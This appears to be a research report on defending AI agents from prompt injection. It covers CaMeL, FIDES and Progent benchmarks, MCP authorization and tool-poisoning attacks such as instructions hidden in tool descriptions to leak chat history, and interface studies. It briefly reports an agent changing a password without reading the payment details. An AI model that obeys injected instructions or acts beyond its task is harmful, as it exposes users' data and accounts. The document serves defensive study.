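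Li and colleagues built their benchmark, AgentDyn, entirely from tasks with such surprises. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignores everything third parties write will fail.

The table shows some of the results, again with one attempt per attack case. Meta SecAlign is a model hardened by training, with no wrapper.

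| Model | Wrapper | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 61.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Progent | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Progent | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| All 12 models tested | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | None | 55.0% | 9.0% |

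CaMeL completed no tasks because it fixes its program before the agent discovers what the task requires, so its perfect security score means little here. Progent can change its rules, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

The problem persisted with stronger models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent lowered the attack success rate by 0.7 percentage points but cut the task completion rate by 55 points, a trade-off few companies would accept for ordinary work.

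The comparison is somewhat unfair to the wrappers because Li and colleagues used attacks that they acknowledge are weak against recent models. When they designed attacks specifically for the scenarios, the success rate against an undefended Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%, and a more skilled attacker would probably do better. Weak attacks can also make hardened models look safer than they are. In this comparison, 9% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, but Narisetty and colleagues cite a 96% success rate for adaptive attacks on it.

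The researchers also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. In practice, a wrapper could ask the employee whenever the plan had to change, which would let the agent complete more tasks but interrupt the employee. Every task in AgentDyn requires a change of plan, so its results are close to the worst case for a defence that plans ahead. Neither benchmark measures how often real work requires such a change.

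Planning ahead is especially hard for agents that operate a screen, because the planning model can't predict what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's design to such agents. The plans were much longer than on AgentDojo and had many more branches to cover what the agent might find. On a small set of tasks, GPT-5 planned far better than the eight other models tested, including the newer GPT-5.1.

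### What the guarantee leaves out

In some tasks, what the agent should do depends on text written by an outsider. For example, a user might ask the agent to read new emails and add any proposed meetings to the calendar. Costa and colleagues classify over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks this way, but at most 10% of the office and travel tasks. Their category is broader than Li and colleagues' tasks that require a new plan. FIDES's yes-or-no answers help when the agent has only a few options. Otherwise the usual solution is to ask the user, who may be tired of such questions or fooled by the same text. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

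The guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it writes. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. No tool call would look wrong, but the user might act on the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can change what the email says, though not who receives it.

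Labels can be wrong too. These systems normally trust whatever the user types, but a user may paste in text from a malicious web page. Tests can hide this problem. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Somebody has to decide whether to trust a shared calendar, a supplier's record or a colleague's document, and a mistake lets an attack through even when the software works perfectly.

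Even correct labels have limits, because, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, information can leak through indirect signals that the tracking doesn't cover.

Policies are just as easy to get wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing Progent's rules by hand is error-prone. Having a language model write them doesn't solve the problem. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, but most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, and the rule-writing model allowed them. Hand-written rules stopped all of these attacks, but Shi and colleagues wrote them with additional knowledge of which tools to trust.

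Finally, an agent can do harm with actions that its policy allows. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. This broke no rule, because the agent had used only trusted data. Attackers can also exploit permitted actions. For example, a seller can use misleading text to get a shopping agent to choose its product over another. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot prevent such attacks.

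### Are fixed rules harder to beat than trained models?

Software around an unchanged agent can almost certainly guarantee protection against the harms its rules cover. An attacker who faces a trained model or a classifier needs to find wording that it misjudges, and repeated attempts help against a trained model. But if the software allows payments only to accounts on a supplier list, no wording in a forged invoice will add the forger's account to that list. Sending more invoices doesn't help him either, because the software checks each one against the same list.

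This advantage of the rule may not extend to the whole system. An attacker can try to influence the parts that aren't fixed, such as the model that writes Progent's rules or the employee who approves exceptions, and each new email gives him another chance.

Researchers have done little to test defences against such attacks. Most of the results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from fixed collections of attacks. Earlier defences also did well on tests of that kind, but did worse when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. Nobody has yet tested these three systems as broadly and independently.

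Progent has had the most adaptive testing. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks, including one that told the rule-writing model to permit the tools the attacker needed. Attack success rose only slightly, even though they approved every change automatically and so got no protection from the solver's warnings.

Narisetty and colleagues tried a similar attack in their replication, describing the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suspect that the gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They tested only one hand-written template on one small model, and did not search automatically for better wording.

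*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on another wrapper, assumes that the attacker has already taken over the model. Its tests insert the malicious tool call directly and check whether the wrapper blocks it, so the results don't depend on the attacker's skill. This is a good way to test a reference monitor, whose guarantee should hold however bad the model's output is, but it covers only the malicious calls that the benchmark's designers thought of.

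Narisetty and colleagues say the next attack to study is one that uses only authorised actions. In the invoice agent's case, a dishonest supplier already on the list could simply add 10% to a genuine bill, and the supplier-list rule would allow the payment. To catch this, the monitor would have to compare the bill with a purchase order that neither the supplier nor the agent can edit.

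## What do tool protocols such as MCP make safer, and what do they leave exposed?

Tool protocols give services a standard way to accept structured requests from agents, such as `pay_invoice`. A wrapper can check such a request more precisely than it can check a click on a screen. The main protocol is MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024.

### How an agent uses an MCP server

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three pieces of software that MCP connects. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. A client inside the host exchanges messages with one or more servers. Each server is a separate program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox or paying an invoice. Local servers run on the user's computer, and remote servers receive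 requests over the internet.

If the company's accounting software had an MCP server, the agent could pay an invoice like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a description of each tool, which the host puts into the model's context.
2. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request.
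3. The server checks the arguments, makes the payment and returns the result.

The description of the payment tool might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pays one invoice from a supplier on the supplier list.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500000 }
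    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "amount_cents"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool. The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts. The annotations are labels for the client. Here they indicate that the tool changes something and that the change may be destructive.

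### What typed requests rule out

This tool can't send money to the forger's account, because it has no field for an account number. The agent supplies a supplier's ID, and the server looks up the account. On the accounting software's website, an agent might be able to change a supplier's bank details or delete old records. The MCP server allows neither unless its developer adds a tool for it. The schema also limits each payment to $5,000, and the MCP specification requires servers to check all inputs.

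Typed requests also make wrappers easier to build. Since July 2026, every request to a remote server has had to name its method and tool in separate headers, according to that month's Model Context Protocol release announcement. A gateway can therefore block `pay_invoice` and allow `look_up_supplier` without interpreting the rest of the message. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to use this feature to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

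A schema checks only the form of a request, so it wouldn't catch a forged or duplicate bill. Types also rule out very little when a tool accepts free text. If a tool called `run_command` takes any string, the agent can do whatever the server's account can do. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) counted 687 tools on 640 public servers whose names and descriptions suggested that the tools ran such commands.

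### How MCP's permission rules developed

The first version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers. Its designers had mainly local servers in mind, which the operating system already separates from outsiders.

The March 2025 revision adopted OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard behind web pages that ask whether an app may access your calendar. The user logs in to the service in a browser and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then issues the app an access token, a string that the app sends with each request. A June 2025 revision required each token to be valid for only one server. Without this rule, a malicious server could take a token it received from a client and use it on another service.

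The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added a way for users to consent to extra permissions during a task, according to its changelog. For example, an agent might start with the scope `files:read`. When it tries to change a file, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, `files:write`. The client can then ask the user to approve it.

The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained. Previously, a client had to open a session with a server and include the session's ID in every later request. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that this tied each client to one machine, which made it hard for operators to spread traffic over many.

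The change was made mainly for reliability, but it also affects security. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, now returns a handle like `batch_71`, and the model includes it in later calls. Anyone who guessed the handle might be able to take over the batch, so a server with authorization has to check that the caller is allowed to use it. The specification states that "a handle is a name, not a capability". In a capability system, holding the token would be enough to authorize its use.

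The same revision tightened authorization, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July 2026. Clients must check which authorization server a response came from, if the response identifies it, and must not reuse credentials with a different server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that these rules apply established OAuth practice and add no fundamentally new concept.

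Even after these revisions, developers can still leave authorization out of a server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table shows the status of some important safeguards.

| Safeguard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Having any authorization | Optional |
| Following the OAuth rules, if a remote server has authorization | Should |
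| Accepting only tokens issued for this server | Must |
| Checking all tool inputs | Must |
| Distrusting annotations from untrusted servers | Must |
| Requesting only the scopes that the client needs | Should |
| Letting a person refuse tool calls | Should |
| Showing the user a tool's inputs before the call | Should |

MCP's strictest rules mostly cover how tokens and messages move between programs. Under the specification, the host's developer largely decides whether a person sees what the agent is about to do.

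### A confused deputy between two services

Many MCP servers are intermediaries. A calendar server, for example, may accept requests from agents and forward them to a separate calendar company. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how such a server can become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The attack works if the server uses a single ID with the calendar company for all its clients:

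1. A user connects an honest client and approves the server on the calendar company's consent page. The company stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a client of his own with the server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks on it. The calendar company finds the cookie and skips the consent page, because the request carries the ID that the user has already approved.
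4. The server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can then use the server as if he were the user.

The calendar company knows that the server is requesting access, but not on behalf of which client. The official guidance therefore requires the server to get the user's consent separately for each client. This attack doesn't involve a language model, so hardening the agent wouldn't prevent it.

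### Descriptions that mislead or change

MCP also gives attackers a new place to put a prompt injection. The model reads every tool's description, so a malicious developer can hide instructions there. *MCPGuard* (2025) recounts an example from Invariant Labs in which a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day` appeared to supply harmless trivia. A modified version sent the user's WhatsApp chat history to an attacker's phone number.

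A malicious server can also interfere with legitimate ones. Its description might include an instruction to call its own tool before any other, or it might offer a tool with the same name as a legitimate one. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell such tools apart, and warns that even server names may not be unique.

Reading the tool descriptions before approving a server gives limited protection, because the server can change them afterwards. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reports that current clients do not alert users to such changes. MCP lets servers notify clients when the list of tools changes, but a dishonest server can withhold the notification.

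*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often public servers change. Kraishan downloaded the whole official registry of 21,643 servers in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Half of these had changed their description, software packages or internet address. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but moved to an address at a different host.

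Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool descriptions, so Kraishan couldn't measure how often those changed. He recommends that clients record a server's address and packages on first use and alert the user if either changes. Clients could do the same for tool descriptions, but users would then see frequent alerts about harmless updates and might stop reading the alerts.

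### Unverified labels and risky combinations

A client can use tool annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, it might run a tool marked read-only without asking, but ask before running one marked destructive. However, the server's developer writes the annotations and nobody verifies them, so a malicious developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

According to a Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026, this design was a compromise. During the original review, one of MCP's creators asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and let each client judge how much weight to give it. If a label is missing, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them and interacts with the outside world.

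Labels are more useful inside a company that runs both the client and the servers. Even there, each label describes a single tool, while the danger often comes from combining tools that may be acceptable alone. The post mentions an attack that researchers demonstrated with a calendar server and a tool for running code. The attacker put instructions in the description of a calendar event, and the agent could carry them out with the code tool after reading the event. Users easily create such combinations because MCP lets them connect servers from different developers in one session. The leak through GitHub's MCP server needed only that one server, because it could reach both public and private repositories.

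Several proposals would add labels for private data and untrusted content. A client could then detect that a session had read something untrusted and require approval before any data left the company. FIDES works similarly, but its rules don't depend on an unknown server describing itself accurately. The blog post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee.

### What have studies of public servers found?

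Estimates of how many servers lack authentication vary widely, mostly because researchers counted different things.

In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 40.6% offered their tools to anyone, 29.0% used fixed keys and 30.5% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

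In Padilla's figures from July 2026, 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth. Many of these used fixed keys instead, so a server without OAuth was not necessarily open. In the one scan that recorded whether servers required a credential, 106 of 464 (23%) let callers use tools without one. Padilla left out servers that answered his first message with an authentication error, which probably removed many of those with OAuth.

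Kraishan searched source code for risky patterns instead of contacting servers. He could obtain code for 14,353 of the servers in the registry. His scanner flagged 9.6% as exposed to the network without authentication. After he checked a sample by hand and corrected for false alarms, the estimate fell to 6.8%. The rate is lower partly because the registry includes many servers that people run on their own computers.

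A login does not guarantee that a server is secure. Zhou and colleagues tested in detail 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. They could test only servers that let any client register automatically and had no strict company access controls, so the sample was not random. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the tested servers. MCP's July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration of this kind in favour of another method, but servers may keep using it for now.

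Openly malicious servers seem to be much rarer than careless ones. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, although it would miss disguised ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted 833 vulnerable servers in four unofficial registries but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Padilla reports "tool poisoning" problems on 47 servers, but he counts servers that an outsider could manipulate as well as those that might attack their users. Malicious packages have so far been more visible in the registry for OpenClaw's skills, where scans found hundreds.

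Users have little information to help them choose a server. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's popularity on GitHub and the number of problems his scanner detected in it.

### How much does one token allow?

Least privilege would let the invoice agent pay only this week's nine genuine bills, once each. An MCP token restricts the agent to one server, and its scopes may exclude some of that server's tools. But a scope normally covers a type of action, not an action on a particular object. With `files:write`, for example, the agent could probably change any file that the user can change through that server. A developer could define narrower scopes, such as one for payments below a certain amount, but would have to write the code that enforces them.

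Permissions also tend to accumulate during a task. When a client asks for an extra scope, the specification recommends that it request its earlier scopes again, so that it keeps access it still needs. An agent that needed `files:write` for a single correction at nine o'clock may still have it at noon. If a server doesn't tell a client at the start which scopes to request, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the basics, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

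Other companies often set the limits on what an MCP server can do. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 passed requests on to another service, whose scopes determined what the server could do there. Such scopes are often broad. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace, including a Slack add-on that shares and creates files in Google Drive but gets permission to see, edit, create and delete all of the user's Drive files. Although these apps were not MCP servers, an MCP server for Google Drive would have to choose from the same scopes.

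Sometimes a task has no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compared the published permission tables of Google and Microsoft. Let *T* be the set of operations a task needs and *A*(*F*) the set that a group of scopes *F* allows. *F* is sufficient if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). Least privilege means choosing a sufficient *F* for which no other sufficient group allows only part of *A*(*F*). Two groups can both meet this condition if each allows something the other doesn't.

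Either of two scopes is enough to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations in 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about damage or about leaks.

Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables and found no single smallest permission for 30 to 33% of Microsoft's tasks and 3% of Google's main set, though real agents' tasks may differ. When he gave six leading models a choice of permissions, they picked one that met the condition 99% of the time. But in 22% of cases, another option was at least as good on all four of his measures of risk, such as the number of services within reach. He suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

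*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes ETDI, a proposed design whose permissions are closer to true capabilities. Each tool receives its own token, which grants only specific rights, such as read-only access. ETDI would limit the invoice agent to the payment tool, but it wouldn't limit the agent's payments to the nine bills. To enforce that limit, the accounting software would have to issue a separate permission for each bill or check every payment against a list of approved ones.

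### Did MCP spread because it asked so little?

MCP spread quickly. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, Google DeepMind confirmed support in April, and Microsoft announced it for Windows 11 the same year, AlgeriaTech reports. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits 97 million times a month. Monthly downloads had passed 400 million by July 2026, and Claude's directory had over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same software repeatedly.

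MCP may have spread partly because it required little of developers, who could publish a server without a login, annotations or a security review. The maintainers write that making annotations optional kept the barrier to entry low. They also report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, so a strict authorization rule in 2024 would probably have deterred some of them. Stricter rules might not have stopped MCP from spreading, though, because developers also wanted a common way to connect agents to services, and support from the largest AI companies would have helped almost any protocol.

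The optimistic view is that safety can be added after everybody uses the protocol. The July 2026 revision gives this view some support. It removed sessions, which broke existing software, yet large companies such as Cloudflare supported the new version from the first day. The maintainers could probably make authorization mandatory too.

Servers that people have already built are harder to change. In a registry whose earliest records date from September 2025, Kraishan found 308 servers that still listed a connection method MCP had deprecated that March. His scanner flagged serious problems in 44% of them, compared with 12% of servers that use the newer method. Few people use optional safeguards, either. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that would stop an agent from publishing private data in a repository, but only about 17% of users turn it on.

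Padilla blames the defaults more than individual developers. He reports that the standard way to create a remote server produces one without authentication. He compares this to the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which in their early days also accepted anyone's connection by default and later needed a large clean-up. He recommends that MCP's software kits turn authorization on by default. This would protect new servers with little extra work for their developers, but existing ones would stay open until somebody updated them.

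The Model Context Protocol roadmap, last updated in November 2026, includes work on tokens that a thief can't use without a secret key. Its priorities for the next release, due in March 2027, don't include mandatory authorization. According to the roadmap, existing servers rely on long-lived tokens and on keys that people paste in by hand, much like the token that the PocketOS agent found.

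## Are agents safer and more reliable on interfaces built for them?

MCP helps only where someone has written a server. On most websites, agents still use pages designed for people. Some researchers and browser developers want sites to offer a separate interface for agents. In most tests, agents with structured tools complete more tasks in fewer steps when the tools cover the task. The evidence that such interfaces are safer is much weaker.

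### The agentic web interface

Lù and colleagues argue that researchers have wrongly focused on teaching agents to use the web as people do, instead of building interfaces for agents. The current approach is expensive. If a page's code fills a million tokens and an agent reads it at each of 20 steps, one task costs $40 at $2 per million tokens. Agents that read the code can also fail when a site's developers rewrite it, even if the site looks the same to a person.

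The mismatch also causes problems for websites. Agents repeatedly load whole pages, which can slow a site down for its human visitors. Owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. As agents get better at solving them, the puzzles get harder, and some legitimate visitors can no longer get in.

The paper's remedy is an "agentic web interface", which a site would offer alongside its ordinary pages. It should follow six principles:

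- Standardised: the same structure and the same actions on every site.
- Human-centric: the user keeps control, and can pause the agent or change its task midway.
- Safe: the site has access controls and defences against malicious agents, malicious content and catastrophic failures.
- Optimal representations: the agent receives what it needs for the task and nothing else.
- Efficient to host: agents' traffic doesn't raise the site's overall load.
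- Developer-friendly: the site's developers can add the interface without disrupting what they already run.

The more concrete suggestions include making agents queue at busy times and sending them small versions of images. A site could also keep a separate access list for agents that lets them do more than its programming interface allows but less than a human user can. Deleting an account might require the user's explicit confirmation, and a passkey or fingerprint could show that the user gave it.

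MCP doesn't do all of this, because it standardises the messages and leaves each developer to design the tools. In the paper's example, a tool that fetches a file from GitHub takes an owner and a repository, while the equivalent for GitLab may require a project ID. Under the proposal, the same action would have the same interface on every service.

Lù and colleagues wrote a position paper and deliberately offered no prototype because they want many groups to share in the design, so nobody can check whether their interface would be safer. Their safety principle is a list of goals. The hardest is a defence against malicious content, which nobody has fully achieved elsewhere.

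### WebMCP

WebMCP is the closest thing to this proposal in a major browser. Google's documentation site, Chrome for Developers (2026), describes it as a proposed web standard. It lets a web page register named functions that an agent in the browser can call. Developers can write the functions in JavaScript or add labels to an existing form.

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a particular processor in a shop's cart. An agent that operates the screen might do this:

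1. Take a screenshot, find the search box and click on it.
2. Type the processor's name and press Enter.
3. Take another screenshot, find the right product among the results and click on it.
4. Take another screenshot, find the "Add to cart" button and click on it.
5. Take a last screenshot to check that the cart now contains the processor.

At each step the agent can misread the page or click in the wrong place. With WebMCP, the shop could register a function like this simplified one:

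```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_cart",
  description: "Adds a product to the shopping cart.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      product_id: { type: "string" },
      quantity: { type: "integer", minimum: 1, maximum: 10 }
    },
    required: ["product_id", "quantity"]
  },
  execute: ({ product_id, quantity }) => addToCart(product_id, quantity)
});
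```

The last line runs the same code as the shop's button. The agent now needs only one call, with the product's ID and a quantity of 1. It still has to find the ID, so the shop would probably register a search function too.

The function runs in the page that the user has open, so the shop's server receives the request with the user's existing login, just as it would after a click. The developer doesn't have to set up the separate tokens that a remote MCP server needs, but also has no scopes to narrow. The agent acts with the user's full authority on the site, and the functions only give it a more orderly way to use that authority.

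Under the draft standard, a function can call `requestUserInteraction()` to ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, such as a purchase. The site's developer decides where to put this command, so it protects users from the agent's mistakes when the shop is honest but doesn't protect them from a dishonest shop.

In its guidance on tool security, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model and that attacks on the web are becoming more common. For example, a function that returns product reviews also returns any prompt injection hidden in them. The guidance asks developers to mark such output as untrusted, and to mark functions that change nothing as read-only. These marks are meant to show the agent when to be careful, but like MCP's annotations they are only hints, and an agent may ignore them. Other websites embedded in the page can't see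 or call its functions by default, which is a firmer protection.

WebMCP remains an experiment. Chrome's team opened it to developers for testing in February 2026. *Ready for Developer Testing* (Chromestatus, 2026) listed no position at that time from the makers of Firefox's and Safari's engines. One reader of the announcement, Tom Jones, objected that there had been no security review and predicted a "privacy nightmare". Johann Hofmann replied for the team that it was working through these questions with Chrome's security staff and a web standards group, and was not yet proposing to ship the feature.

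In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) announced an origin trial of WebMCP starting with Chrome 149. An origin trial lets sites use an experimental feature with real visitors for a limited time. In October, Chrome's documentation still described WebMCP as subject to change. According to the documentation, an agent has to visit a site to learn whether it offers any functions, and developers of complex sites will probably have to restructure their code.

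Apple's App Intents framework, released with iOS 16 in 2022, does something similar for phone apps. It lets developers declare actions with names and typed parameters, which Siri and the Shortcuts app can run without anyone tapping through the app's screens. Developers can require the user to unlock the phone or confirm an action before it runs. Apple designed App Intents for voice commands and users' own shortcuts, before today's agents existed, but agents need much the same kind of interface.

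### Do structured tools make agents more reliable?

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents in four simulated online shops on 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a checkout. Some agents browsed the shops' ordinary pages, reading the page structure rather than screenshots, while others called functions through MCP. Averaged over four models, the browsing agents completed 57% of tasks and the MCP agents 62%. The differences in time and cost were larger, with a task taking 291 seconds and $0.52 by browsing but 62 seconds and $0.27 through MCP. The browsing cost was still far below Lù and colleagues' worst case of $40.

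Part of the gain may come from the search method rather than the interface. The MCP agents used a search that matches products by meaning, while the browsing agents had to use each shop's plain text search. Tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out depend less on search, and results on those tasks varied by model. GPT-5 completed 67% of them by browsing and 93% through MCP, but the older GPT-4.1 completed all of them by browsing and only 73% through MCP.

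In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested agents on desktop software, including office programs and a code editor. They took 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark for agents that operate a screen, and added 158 tools. At every step the agent could either call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. The table shows results with a limit of 50 steps per task.

| Model | Tasks completed, screen only | Tasks completed, screen and tools | Average steps, screen only | Average steps, screen and tools |
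|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |

Tools roughly doubled the success rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were poor at operating a screen. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six models, gained only three percentage points. The tools may also have suited the tasks unusually well, because many came from code that o3 wrote to solve OSWorld's own tasks. Reviewers then removed tools that were useful for only one task.

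In about five of every six tasks that Claude completed, it used a tool when one would help and did without when none would. Jia and colleagues nonetheless conclude that agents use tools too seldom, citing Claude's "tool invocation rate" of 36.3%. That rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent both succeeded and made the right choice about using tools, so it can't exceed Claude's success rate of 43.3%. Claude's main weakness was harder tasks. When a task called for four rounds of tool use, it succeeded 16.7% of the time with tools and never by screen alone.

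Offering more tools didn't always help either. The researchers normally showed the agent only the tools for the application it was using. When they showed Gemini all 158 tools, its success rate with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

Agents limited to tools do worse when some of the tools they need are missing. In *MCPWorld* (2025), an agent completed 70.65% of tasks by screen, 53.23% with tools alone and 75.12% with both. *GUI vs. CLI* compares agents that operate the screen with agents that type commands using prepared "skills" for each application. On matched tasks, the best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. After the researchers filled gaps in the skills, the command-line agent completed 69.3%. They used the benchmark's checker to guide the additions, so a developer who can't see users' tasks in advance would probably gain less.

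*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports the largest advantage for structured operation. On its 45 phone tasks, command-line agents beat screen agents by 27 to 47 percentage points and needed about half as many steps. No screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps, probably because each screenshot shows only one app and the agent has to remember the rest. However, the researchers chose the 45 tasks to favour the command line. At least one command-line agent also had a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, while the screen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

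### Are agents outgrowing the problem?

The case for rebuilding interfaces is much weaker if agents become as good with a screen as with tools, and recent results suggest that this is happening. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models the same tasks through a screen and through text commands, with the same operations available in both. The scores were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and the models scored higher with the screen on two. They recall that only two years earlier, agents that used a screen struggled to click precisely and were far behind agents with purpose-built programming interfaces.

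Their experiment is only partly relevant to office work. The tasks involved finding a way through a building or marking an object in a video, and the researchers built the on-screen software themselves, with clear controls for exactly the operations each task required. An agent that does well with such software may still struggle with an old accounting program where the right button is three menus deep. Aggarwal and Welleck also acknowledge that equal success doesn't mean equal speed.

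Screen agents also have the advantage that they can use any software a person can use. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, point to old software in finance and healthcare, industrial control systems and many closed-source applications that have no programming interface. They put the share of company workflows accessible only through graphical interfaces at 60 to 80%, but that estimate comes from a 2018 source, so it shows only that the share was once large. Somebody would have to build an agent interface for such software, and its maker may have gone out of business.

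### The Opus 4.6 comparison

None of these experiments measured prompt injection. The most often cited figures on whether the interface affects safety come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. An automated attacker from Gray Swan never succeeded against the model in a coding test, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In a test where the model operated a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat described the second test as "that same attack" in a different setting, which would mean the screen caused the whole difference.

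The screen test used a different attack. Anthropic had obtained a stronger attacker for it because an earlier version of the test had become too easy. Opus 4.5 already resisted every attack in that version when it used extended thinking, which means reasoning at length before acting. Against the old attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had a 0% attack success rate on the screen as well, at both one attempt and 200.

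The coding test also gave the agent different tasks and the attacker different goals from those in the screen test. The screen test was small. Its percentages fit a set of 14 scenarios, so the 78.6% success rate for 200 attempts would mean success in 11 of them. Anthropic adds that the model always came across the injection in these simplified scenarios, but wouldn't always do so in real use.

Other models in the same system card don't show a consistent pattern. The table gives attack success rates without additional safeguards.

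| Model | Coding, 1 attempt | Screen, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Screen, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 18.3% | 41.8% | 70.0% | 92.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard thinking | 31.6% | 19.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |

With standard thinking, a single attack on Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to succeed in the coding test than in the screen test, even though the screen test used a stronger attacker. This would be hard to explain if the screen itself were the main weakness.

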